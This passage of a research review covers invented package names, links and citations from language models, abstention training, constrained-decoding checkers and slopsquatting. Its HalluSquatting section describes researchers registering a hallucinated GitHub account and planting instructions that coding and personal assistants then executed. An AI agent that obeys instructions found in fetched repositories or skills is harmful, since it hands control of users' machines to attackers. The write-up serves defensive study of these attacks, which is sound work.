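The argument changes when answers are graded by checking a registry, because p is then the probability that the name exists, not that it answers the question. A model asked for an obscure package could name NumPy and be almost certain to pass. However large the penalty for invented names, abstaining would not be the better choice for a model that knows at least one real name. A reward can favour admitting ignorance only if it also depends on whether the name is right for the task. The reward in *ATTRICITE* does depend on this, but it gives 0 both for the wrong paper and for no answer, so guessing is still the better choice.

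#### Telling models the penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. They then tried a simple remedy in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

The remedy reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a ranking by accuracy would have put the more careful version lower. With a penalty of 1 for each error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Most rankings use accuracy or something close to it. The researchers reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

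When the questions stated the penalty, the models abstained more as it rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The experiment involved no training. Instructions alone did not make these models cautious enough, so training that rewards abstention could still help.

### Rewarding abstention

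*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built the penalty into reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which corresponds to the 50% threshold. The paper compared this with a right-or-wrong reward that also gave abstentions −1. Only under the three-valued reward does "I don't know" score higher than a wrong answer.

The table also includes R-Tuning, a form of fine-tuning. The researchers had the model try each training question 256 times and trained it to reply "I don't know" to those it never got right. The figures are averages over four sets of factual questions that the models answered without retrieval.

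| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
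| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention and made both models wrong more often than before training, as expected from the scoring argument. With the three-valued reward, Llama gave nearly as many correct answers as before, so its extra abstentions mostly replaced errors. Qwen lost more, giving about a third fewer correct answers than the version trained on the right-or-wrong reward. R-Tuning made Qwen refuse so often that it lost more than half of its original correct answers.

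A three-valued reward can also fail completely. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when a model is seldom right. Suppose six of eight answers to a question are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstentions have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong answers about −0.6. If most questions look like this, the model learns to abstain before it has found correct answers to learn from. Once all eight answers are abstentions, they earn the same reward and learning stops. Wei and colleagues' models did not fall into this trap, so the risk presumably depends on how often a model is right at the start.

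*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that adapts to the model. Its base value is 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering the question correctly. The trainer lowers the reward when the model abstains too often overall and raises it when the model abstains too rarely.

These thresholds describe incentives, which trained models don't always follow fully. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model could get the maximum reward by abstaining on every question. Yet Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions in one test and 27.5% in another, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% relative to its earlier level. The paper's explanation is that the model changed its behaviour least by keeping the answers it was confident about.

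### From unanswerable maths to unanswerable facts

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning on how often models decline to answer. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems with a reward for correct answers. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%.

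They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions made by OpenAI's o3-mini. For example, one original problem gives a speaking rate of 150 words per minute and asks how long a speech should be, and the unanswerable version leaves out the rate. The model being trained earned 1 for answering a solvable problem correctly or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

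This restored the models' tendency to decline, and the change carried over to factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of these questions, compared with 1% after ordinary training. The share rose from 9% to 99% for its instruction-tuned version and from 1% to 70% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 16% to 35% for a small model specialised in maths. Accuracy on solvable maths usually fell by no more than five points, but by up to ten on a test of 40 problems.

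This training covered only maths, so the result is some of the best evidence that abstention can spread from one subject to another. But every factual question in the test was unanswerable. A model that declined all factual questions would have scored 100%, so the test didn't measure how often the models refuse factual questions they could have answered.

The training rewarded models for recognising questions that nobody could answer, but not for admitting that they didn't know an answer that existed. In that case, declining earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing could only help the score. This also weakens Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. When a user asks for an obscure but real paper, the model has to recognise that it doesn't know the paper, which this reward didn't encourage.

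### Does one kind of error fall when another does?

No published experiment appears to have trained a model against one kind of invented name, such as packages, and then tested it on another, such as citations. None appears to have trained a model only on whether things exist and then counted its misgrounded claims. Spracklen and colleagues leave even npm packages to future work. Naboulsi's truthfulness probe failed on invented citations, which is a reason not to assume that the benefit would spread.

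The closest comparison comes from models that answer questions about pictures. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) studied questions whose wording contradicts the picture, for example by mentioning an object that isn't there. The researchers found attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the input) that contributed to errors about objects, then switched them off and measured errors about attributes and relations too.

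| Kind of error | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28.8% → 22.5% | 30.5% → 25.9% |
| Attributes | 55.4% → 48.4% | 55.7% → 44.3% |
| Relations | 56.9% → 47.4% | 58.8% → 55.5% |

All three kinds of error fell, so false claims that something exists and false claims about real things seem to share part of their cause in these models. The researchers think the heads make a model accept the premise of a question. Accepting a premise is closer to believing a false name supplied by the user, as in Dasu and colleagues' tests, than to inventing a name unprompted.

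*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the benefit of a similar edit depended on the type of error. The edit helped only four of five models even on new questions about whether objects exist. One model improved by 29% to 68% on the original test, but little of that gain carried over to the new one. Both studies edited models by hand after training, and neither shows what training on existence claims would do.

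More evidence suggests that abstention and calibration can spread beyond the training task. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model only on maths to give confidence estimates that matched its accuracy. On obscure factual questions the model was hardly ever right, but its estimates were about as informative as those of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also did well on a measure of whether it gave its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The result therefore doesn't seem to come from reporting low confidence every time, which could make a model that is nearly always wrong look well calibrated.

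The effects of such training can spread unevenly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The model abstained more on little-known facts outside its training subjects, but hardly at all on the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark.

Very little training may be enough to change when a model abstains. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) used one unanswerable question for ten training steps, with 32 attempts at each step, and reports that this one example was enough. One question can't teach a model much about the world, so the training probably made it use information it already had about whether to answer. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models leave some of that information unused.

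These results support the claim that such training makes a model more honest in general, but only where the reward covers abstention. They give little reason to expect broader honesty from a model that has only learned to replace invented package names with real ones.

Abstention can also spread to sound claims. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), models had to object to claims that had too little evidence, such as those that ignored a confounding factor. In the most successful of four conditions, the model objected to every faulty claim in the test and rejected only 3 of 281 sound ones. In another, it rejected 91% of the sound claims.

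A model can also become more accurate by saying less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that caution learned on short questions carried over to long answers. A larger share of the claims in those answers was correct, but there were fewer of them. Readers of the shorter answers could not tell what the model had been unsure of and left out.

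## Checking names when the model writes them

The argument for checking is that a model doesn't need to be honest if a program catches every invented name in its output. The strictest checkers run while the model is writing and prevent it from finishing an invented name. Others look names up afterwards and send any invented ones back to the model or to a person for correction.

### Blocking invented package names

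PackMonitor, the Tsinghua researchers' software, changes the probabilities from which the model's next token is chosen. Inside an install command, it sets the probability of every token that could not lead to a listed name to zero, then scales up the rest:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose the list contains only `numpy`, `numba` and `pandas`, and the model has written `pip install num`. For the next token, the model gives "py" a probability of 0.3, "ba" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.6 between them. After the change, "py" has 0.75, "ba" has 0.25 and everything else has zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a whole entry, so it can't stop at `num`. Programmers also use this technique, called constrained decoding, for other kinds of output. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), for example, applies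 it to calls to web services.

PackMonitor's list of real packages had 706,618 names from PyPI. Converting the list into a form the software can search token by token takes about four seconds, so PackMonitor does this once and loads the stored result in under a tenth of a second.

The researchers tested five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters on automatically generated programming requests. They compared PackMonitor with retrieval, which adds real package names to the prompt, and with self-refinement, in which the model reviews its own answer. PackMonitor reduced the share of invented names to zero for every model. The table shows the rates of invented names without PackMonitor and the time it added to an average answer.

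| Model | No defence | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Time added by PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 0.25 s (13%) |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.3% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 0.58 s (24%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.06 s (7%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 0.25 s (28%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 0.12 s (8%) |

With PackMonitor, the models recommended no invented packages but kept recommending real ones. Four of them recommended slightly fewer packages than before, and CodeLlama recommended more. Their HumanEval scores did not change, but this is weak evidence that the method is harmless, because PackMonitor acts only inside install commands and HumanEval problems rarely need one.

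The zero also applies only to install commands, which appeared in just 7% of the outputs in the study of 16 models described earlier. *PackMonitor* does not cover import lines or the files in which programmers list a project's dependencies. A model using it could still import an invented package, which the programmer might then try to install by hand.

### Real names that don't help

Constrained decoding removes invented names without giving the model any new knowledge. If the model assigns most of its probability to an invented name, the software discards it and picks the most likely real name. The PackMonitor tests measured whether the packages existed, not whether they suited the task.

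Kitsios, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *No More Import Errors*, asked models to write tests for Python and Java projects and allowed only imports that would work in each project. They built the list of allowed imports from the software installed for that project, so it excluded real packages that the project didn't have.

The simplest version of the method often led the model to write one useless import after another. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B tried to import NumPy into a project that did not include it. The software took effect only after the model had written `import`, so the model had to complete the line with something else. It then started another line to import NumPy, and kept writing valid but useless imports until it ran out of space. With the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the simple method prevented 22 import errors in one set of Java tasks, but 16 of those attempts ended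 in repeated useless imports.

Kitsios and colleagues changed the software in two ways. It now follows two possible continuations and compares their total probabilities, so it can reject a line beginning with `import` if the alternative is more probable overall. It also lets the model write freely until an import fails, then checks whether the same class exists elsewhere in the project and, if so, corrects the location. In the set of Java tasks above, these changes reduced the number of streaks from 16 to one.

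The full method eliminated import errors in every setting. By comparison, 45% of them remained with retrieval, and 43% remained when the model could retry after seeing its error messages. In one series of retries, a model tried to import `serialize` from a part of the web framework Django that didn't contain it, then twice tried `ClassSerializer`, which wasn't there either. With the constraint, it chose `serializer_factory` on the first attempt, and the test worked.

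Such success was unusual, however. On average, only 14% of the tests that had failed with an import error became correct. The share of all tests that were correct rose by one to four percentage points in seven of eight settings and did not rise in the eighth. The harder-errors view predicts that errors in names will disappear but most of the failures will remain, as happened here.

A constraint can also do harm if its list of allowed names is incomplete. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (2026) restricted models to the functions and parameters described in a library's documentation. The models invented fewer names on one set of problems, but results on two other sets varied by model. In some cases fewer programs worked, which the paper attributes to gaps in the documentation.

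### Defences without a strict list

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven ways to reduce invented names without retraining, none of which blocks unlisted names. The researchers asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks, 1,000 each in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust.

They first corrected a fault in earlier counts, which treated Python's standard library modules, such as `os` and `math`, as invented because PyPI doesn't list them. These modules come with Python, so nobody has to install them. Adding them to the list of valid names lowered the rate of invented Python packages, measured without any defence, from 32.3% to 24.7%.

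| Defence | How it works | Python, uncorrected | Python, corrected | Average, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Picks tokens at random according to their probabilities | 32.3% | 24.7% | 29.7% |
| Retrieval | Adds package information from the registry to the prompt | 14.3% | 11.5% | 18.1% |
| Self-refinement | Has the model criticise and revise its answer | 28.4% | 19.0% | 25.6% |
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the likeliest token | 27.4% | 19.3% | 25.6% |
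| Nudging | Lets a second model supply tokens when the first is unsure | 30.4% | 21.3% | 26.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model prefers more than a weaker one does | 32.6% | 26.7% | 29.8% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Compares early and late layers of one model at selected tokens | 34.8% | 27.6% | 33.8% |
| DoLa | Compares early and late layers throughout | 38.9% | 32.3% | 38.0% |

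The correction even changes the order. Greedy decoding looks better than self-refinement in the uncorrected Python figures and slightly worse in the corrected ones.

Retrieval was the best defence on average, but it raised the average rate for JavaScript from about 23% to 36%. The researchers suspect the cause was their index of npm packages or the way they searched it. The three contrastive methods were developed to make models more factual in ordinary prose, and none lowered the average rate. With DoLa, the two DeepSeek models did especially badly, inventing most of the names in all four languages.

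Greedy decoding needs no extra computation and also scored best on whether the packages suited the task. The researchers had written each task from the description of a real package, so they could check whether a model recommended that package or a similar one. This is a rough measure, because a package with a different description may do the job just as well.

In a harder test, the prompt itself told the model to install a package that does not exist. Mistral 7B had the lowest average rate of invented names under ordinary prompts, but its rate rose by 48 percentage points in this test. Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language. The other defences only adjust the model's own probabilities, and the false name is already likely because it appears in the prompt. Even with retrieval or self-refinement, models usually still invented a large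 share of names, though retrieval held one small Gemma model to 11% in Python.

### Checking and correcting links

Web search does not stop models from inventing web addresses. Rao and colleagues tested eight models with search, and also two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links these systems gave were dead and absent from the Wayback Machine, so the researchers counted them as hallucinated.

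The top of that range comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent. The other agent, from OpenAI, invented 3.5% of its links, and the eight search models invented between 3.0% and 8.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that the Gemini agent may combine addresses from several pages it has retrieved, while OpenAI's may stick more closely to pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current products may do better or worse.

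The researchers then gave three models with web search a checking tool called urlhealth. It requests each address and returns one of four verdicts:

- **Live:** the page loads.
- **Dead:** the page is missing, but the Wayback Machine has a copy.
- **Likely hallucinated:** the page is missing and there is no copy.
- **Unknown:** the site returned another response or did not connect.

The model could replace or remove a bad link and check again, for as many rounds as it needed. On 435 questions written by experts, the share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

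These final rates are somewhat too good, because the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links. Many sites block automated visitors or charge for access. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, the unclassified links would add one or two dead links for every hundred links checked, which is more than the tool had confirmed.

The procedure also depends on the model acting on the verdicts. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds. It finished with 7.5% of its links broken. PackMonitor avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model to act on verdicts. Rao and colleagues propose a rule for links that is closer to PackMonitor's approach, allowing a model to cite only pages it has visited.

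### Checking references before publication

A reference checker has to read a citation, find the work and compare the details. The system in *CiteAudit* extracts each reference from a PDF, then looks for it first among references it has already verified, then on the web, and finally in scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. A language model compares the results with the reference at each stage. The researchers tested this system, GPTZero's commercial checker and several general models on 2,889 correct references and 467 that were fabricated or had serious errors, all taken from real papers.

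| Checker | Correct references flagged | Faulty references caught |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's system | 149 (5%) | 444 (95%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 412 (14%) | 351 (75%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 756 (26%) | 349 (75%) |
| GPTZero | 1,358 (47%) | 338 (72%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,379 (48%) | 366 (78%) |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 correct references in an easier test, where researchers created the faulty references by altering clean records. Real reference lists are messier, so a checker's score on tidy examples is a poor guide to how well it will work at a journal. The team that built the best system also built the test, so that system's score may be inflated.

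When fabrications are rare, even a 5% false alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 0.4% of references on arXiv are fabricated, which would be about 40 in 10,000. CiteAudit's system would catch 38 of them but also flag about 510 correct references. A paper with 50 correct references would get two or three false flags from CiteAudit's system and more than 20 from GPTZero. A publisher could use CiteAudit's system to decide what a person should check, but could not fairly reject papers based on its flags alone.

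Court filings need the same caution because the planted-error test described earlier used implausible fakes. GPT-5's perfect score on nonexistent cases therefore doesn't show how often it would err on the more convincing inventions that lawyers have actually filed.

### Checking compared with training

Training helps even when nobody runs a checker, but a checker can be added to old models that won't be retrained. But constrained decoding needs control over the model's token probabilities, which customers of closed models usually lack. Kitsios and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having a constrained local model write the imports and GPT-5.2 write the rest of each test. On one set of Java tasks, the pair produced 50 correct tests out of 103, compared with 47 for GPT-5.2 alone. GPT-5.2 still added a few imports of its own that failed.

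Training doesn't slow a model's answers, but every form of checking takes some time. PackMonitor adds only a fraction of a second. The import checker added 16 to 21 seconds to tests that already took minutes to write, but it can save time later by leaving fewer errors to repair. When gpt-oss had started with a failed import, generating and repairing the test took 584 seconds with the checker and 929 without it. The checker saved no time with Llama.

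Both approaches depend on a clean registry, but a mistake is easier to fix in a checker. An operator can delete a bad name from PackMonitor's list, or replace the whole list with packages that a company has approved, whereas a model trained on the bad name needs more training. But a checker's list also goes out of date. Churilov found that old lists had made newly published packages look invented, and with an old list PackMonitor would stop a model from recommending those packages at all. Updating the list more often fixes this, but also lets in an attacker's new packages sooner.

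The approaches also differ in what they tell the user. A reference checker flags a suspect reference, and a person can dispute the flag. PackMonitor acts before the name appears, so the user sees an ordinary install command and has no reason to suspect that the model would otherwise have written a different name. If the user asks for a package that doesn't exist, the command might install another one without explanation. Training may not avoid this problem, since adaptive unlearning also replaces invented names with real ones.

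Spracklen and colleagues object that such methods treat the symptoms, because the model's underlying rate of invention stays the same. The Tsinghua researchers reply that this rate is harmless if no invented name reaches the output, whereas every trained model still outputs some. Their reply is convincing for install commands when the list of valid names is sound. Even after adaptive unlearning, the better of the two models invented about one name in 40 on prompts similar to those it was trained on.

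The objection is stronger for the rest of the program. Kitsios and colleagues examined tests that still failed after the checker had fixed their imports. In Python, the most common cause was an attribute error, which occurs when a program tries to use a function or property that a real object doesn't have. These errors accounted for 41 of 168 failures in Python and 78 of 174 in Java. Many of them are presumably invented names too, in code the checker didn't cover.

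## How the risks differ when an invented name can be registered

Most invented package names do little harm because the install command fails, and the programmer or coding agent looks for another package. But the command fails only while nobody has registered the name. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Unlike most false claims, the claim that an invented package exists can therefore become true. If a stranger registers the name, the install command will download the stranger's code.

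### Slopsquatting and typosquatting

Slopsquatting requires little of the attacker. In the threat model that Churilov adopts from the earlier study of 16 models, the attacker has no access to the model, the company that runs it or the victim's computer. The attacker only has to publish a package under the invented name and wait for a programmer to install it on a model's recommendation. According to Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, such packages usually steal the passwords and access keys they find on the programmer's machine. Publishing is free, so the main expense is querying models, which cost Churilov an estimated $1,160 for the whole study.

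Because a lookup would accept the attacker's package, Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when, as well as whether it exists.

Typosquatting, the older form of this attack, relies on people mistyping the name of a popular package. In 2017 an attacker published `crossenv`, which programmers could easily type when they meant `cross-env`. npm now refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones. People who mistype a name can also spot the mistake when they reread the command, because they know which name they meant. A programmer who takes a name from a model may have no correct name to compare it with.

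Durnas argues that npm's similarity rule does not stop slopsquatting, because invented names need not resemble real ones. This seems only partly true. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names (88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript), and 54 of those names are one character away from a real package's name. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since the two registries together hold about five million names.

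Existing rules block some of the shared names. Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team, which reported that outsiders could register only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on it. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 JavaScript names. Four of the other six are in a part of npm's namespace that one organisation controls.

A name that all five models invent is especially useful to an attacker, because registering it once could reach users of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A name that a model invents only once is nearly useless, since an attacker can't register it in advance. The danger therefore depends on how predictably models invent names as well as how often. Training could halve the overall rate by removing one-off inventions and still leave attackers with as many useful names as before. Churilov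 recommends that future studies report the names that models share as well as each model's rate.

People also create this opening for attackers without a model. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of MikroORM, a database library, and finding a command for a package that nobody had published, so an attacker could have registered its name.

### How often someone registers an invented name

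In November 2026, Churilov checked 2,282 names that the five models had invented in April. In about six months, someone had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. One of the 25 carried malware, which npm has since removed. Another 22 contain files that Churilov did not inspect, one is a placeholder whose publisher says it reserves the name, and one contains no code. The number of harmful packages could therefore be from one to 23.

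It is hard for outsiders to tell why someone registered a name, because researchers also register them to study or prevent attacks. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks harmful packages, reports that 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to the public database OSV between October 2024 and January 2025 came from bug-bounty researchers, who earn rewards for finding security flaws.

About 4.5% of the packages that the five models named were invented. If registrations were spread evenly over those mentions, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a name that someone later registered, and one in 50,000 to known malware. Attackers would presumably prefer the names that models invent most often, so the true figures could be higher. The risk is small for someone who asks a chatbot one question, but larger for a company whose agents install thousands of packages.

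At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. Thirteen are the npm placeholders mentioned earlier, and the other ten are no longer on PyPI. This does not show that the attackers got the names from models. An attacker and a model could independently arrive at the same shortened form of a real package's name, or the model may have learned the name from text written while the package was available.

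### What happened when a list of names leaked

Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI and Socket on 29 April 2026, and the next day accidentally put it in a public code repository. A copy also went into an open archive. Churilov noticed the mistake in July but only removed the list from the repository's history and restricted the archived files on 7 November. Someone else's public copy of the repository still contains the list.

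Churilov used the leak to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them, comparing the leaked names with 128 unpublished ones that exactly four of the five models had invented. Churilov fixed the plan before checking the registries. The main comparison used only groups of names of similar length and frequency that included both leaked and unpublished names. None of the 87 leaked names in these groups had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones.

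The difference was −2.0 percentage points (95% interval −6.9 to +2.5). The experiment found no sign that the leak encouraged registrations, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect. If people normally register 1% of such names, the leak would have had to raise the rate to about 10.5% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The study could easily have missed a doubling to 2%, and even at that rate there would be about a one in six chance that all 87 names stayed unregistered.

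The archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if a list of invented names became widely known.

Churilov's earlier papers had also printed 13 of the 104 names. Someone registered one of those 13, but the package was empty. No one registered any of the 91 names that appeared only in the leaked list. One registration is too few to show that printing a name affects whether someone registers it.

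### Researchers' demonstrations

Lanyado's `huggingface-cli` is still among the best evidence that people install packages that models invent. Durnas reports that the empty package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months in early 2024. Automated services download new packages too, so Lanyado also published a dummy package to help judge how many downloads were genuine, according to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*. Some of the genuine downloads may not have come directly from a model's answer, because the technology company Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

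The name `react-codeshift` spread mainly through copying. Eriksen traced it to a single update in October 2025 that added 47 AI-written skills, which are instruction files that tell an agent how to do a particular job. By January 2026, 237 public repositories contained the false command. Nearly all were copies of the original, and one had been translated into Japanese.

After Eriksen claimed the name, the package had about 74 downloads on the first day and then one to four a day. A first-day burst is normal because mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package, but downloads of an unused package usually then fall to zero. Eriksen attributes the continuing downloads to agents following the skills. The downloads are few, but they show that training a model not to invent names and checking the names it does invent are not enough. Once a false name is in a skill, even a model that never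 invents names may install the package because its instructions tell it to. A check at installation could catch the name, but just looking up whether the package exists would work only until someone registered it.

#### HalluSquatting

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, extend slopsquatting to code repositories and skills, and call the result HalluSquatting. People often refer to a repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by its short name, so the agent has to supply the owner's account name to complete the address. If the model invents an account name that is not taken, an outsider can register it and put a repository there.

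The agent then reads the repository's written instructions and may obey them, for example by running a command that gives the attacker control of the computer. The attacker can therefore harm the user without hiding malicious code in a working package. Spira and colleagues warn that an attacker could build a botnet, a network of computers that the attacker controls, because many agents could fetch the same repository.

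Researchers asked six models for the command to copy each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. The models gave the wrong address 92.4% of the time for ten popular repositories created in 2025, but only 0.9% of the time for five well-known older ones. Models gave correct addresses only for repositories created before their training data ended, so missing knowledge explains these errors well. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, the model named an owner account that did not exist and that an outsider could have registered.

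Most of the errors disappeared when an agent searched the web first. In one set of tests with the coding agent Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the agent searched, compared with four of 442 (0.9%) when it didn't. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. For one repository, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 80% of runs when the user asked it to print the command, but never when told to copy the repository.

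The researchers then registered one invented account and tested whether coding assistants would carry out instructions placed there. The full attack worked in 20% to 65% of 20 attempts, depending on the assistant and the test. Similar attacks on three personal assistants, using false skill names, worked in 40% to 100% of ten attempts.

To avoid harming anyone, the researchers made sure the skills they published under false names did the same job as the originals, and they added the harmful instructions only on their own machine. They did not test whether the platforms' malware scanners would have stopped a real attacker, so real attacks may succeed less often than these tests did. But with one assistant, 127 of 140 attempts to install 14 skills led to a name that nobody had registered, so the opportunity was not limited to one example.

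Spira and colleagues recommend that agents search before fetching anything. They also suggest that platforms register likely false names themselves and redirect users to the real resource. Registering names can also protect people, as when Lanyado and Eriksen claimed names before an attacker could. It works only for names that a defender has predicted, and someone must keep control of each one.

### Attacks with plausible names

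Criminals have also published many harmful packages with names a model might plausibly invent, but it is much harder to show that they took the names from models. The origin matters for estimating how much safer people would be if models invented fewer names. If attackers are instead exploiting typing errors or confusion inside a company, better models will not stop them.

Koi Security describes a campaign called PhantomRaven that began in August 2025 and involved 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. The visible packages looked harmless, but installing one fetched malicious code from the attacker's server, and that code stole access keys and details of the victim's system. The download total is not a count of victims, because at the rate Eriksen gives for new packages, mirrors and scanners would account for about 10,000 of the downloads on the first day alone.

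Koi Security says the attacker chose the names to exploit hallucinations. One was `unused-imports`, a shortened form of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. A model could plausibly shorten the name this way, but so could a person, and the company shows no model output containing the shortened name. Durnas considers the same package a possible case of slopsquatting but admits that "we can't prove what the attackers intend with the names".

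In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) identified 88 more packages from three later waves. An update to the post added a claim that a known security researcher had made the packages as an experiment. If that is true, it is unclear whether to count them as an attack or a demonstration.

#### The npm campaign of August 2026

In early August 2026, an attacker published hundreds of malicious npm packages in about 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counted 788, and Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) counted 789. The packages downloaded more malware for Windows, macOS and Linux that could steal data and control the computer remotely. The malicious code ran when a program imported the package, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it.

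The attack was real, but the evidence that its package names came from models is weak. Despite its title, the OpenSourceMalware report says only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". It describes no test in which a model produced any of the names. The headline of Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* ("Nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations"), omits this caution.

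Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) explains the names more simply and does not mention model output. The attacker seems to have generated many of them automatically by combining recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (a common abbreviation of "buy now, pay later"), with other words. A model would direct its users to such a package only if it invented exactly the same name.

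Another possible explanation is dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under a name that a company uses internally, so that the company's software fetches the public package by mistake. The Hacker News (2026) describes the campaign as a possible development of Moika, a dependency-confusion campaign from April. The August malware also mentioned Russian financial institutions, which fits an attempt to imitate payment companies' internal software.

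The published evidence shows only that the names looked plausible. Researchers could test whether models produce these names by giving ordinary programming tasks to models released before August and counting how often the attacker's names appear. They would also need to compare that count with the count for similar names the attacker had not used, because a model asked enough questions will eventually produce many plausible names.

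#### Web addresses

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a related test on web addresses. It gave two small commercial models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, then monitored about 250,000 unregistered domains from their answers. In five of its six published examples, someone registered the domain between 23 and 51 days after the models had produced it. One of these domains hosted a site that imitated a postal service's marketplace to steal payment details.

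This shows that models can predict some of the names attackers will use, but not that the attackers consulted a model. In the sixth example, the attacker registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. Unit 42 takes this to mean that attackers and models arrived at the same name independently. The attacker behind the fake marketplace used an AI assistant to build the site, but that does not show where the domain name came from. With 250,000 domains on the list, including brand names joined to ordinary words such as "business" and "login", some matches are likely by chance.

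Where the name came from makes little difference to someone who follows the link. Of the 2.1 million addresses the models produced, 13,229, or 0.6%, were already known to be malicious. Unlike an invented package, a false address may harm someone who never installs anything, for example by leading them to a page with a password prompt.

### Invented cases and papers

An outsider cannot add an opinion to a court's records, so nobody can make the *Varghese* ruling real by registering it. The harm comes from people believing the ruling exists, or spending time finding out that it doesn't.

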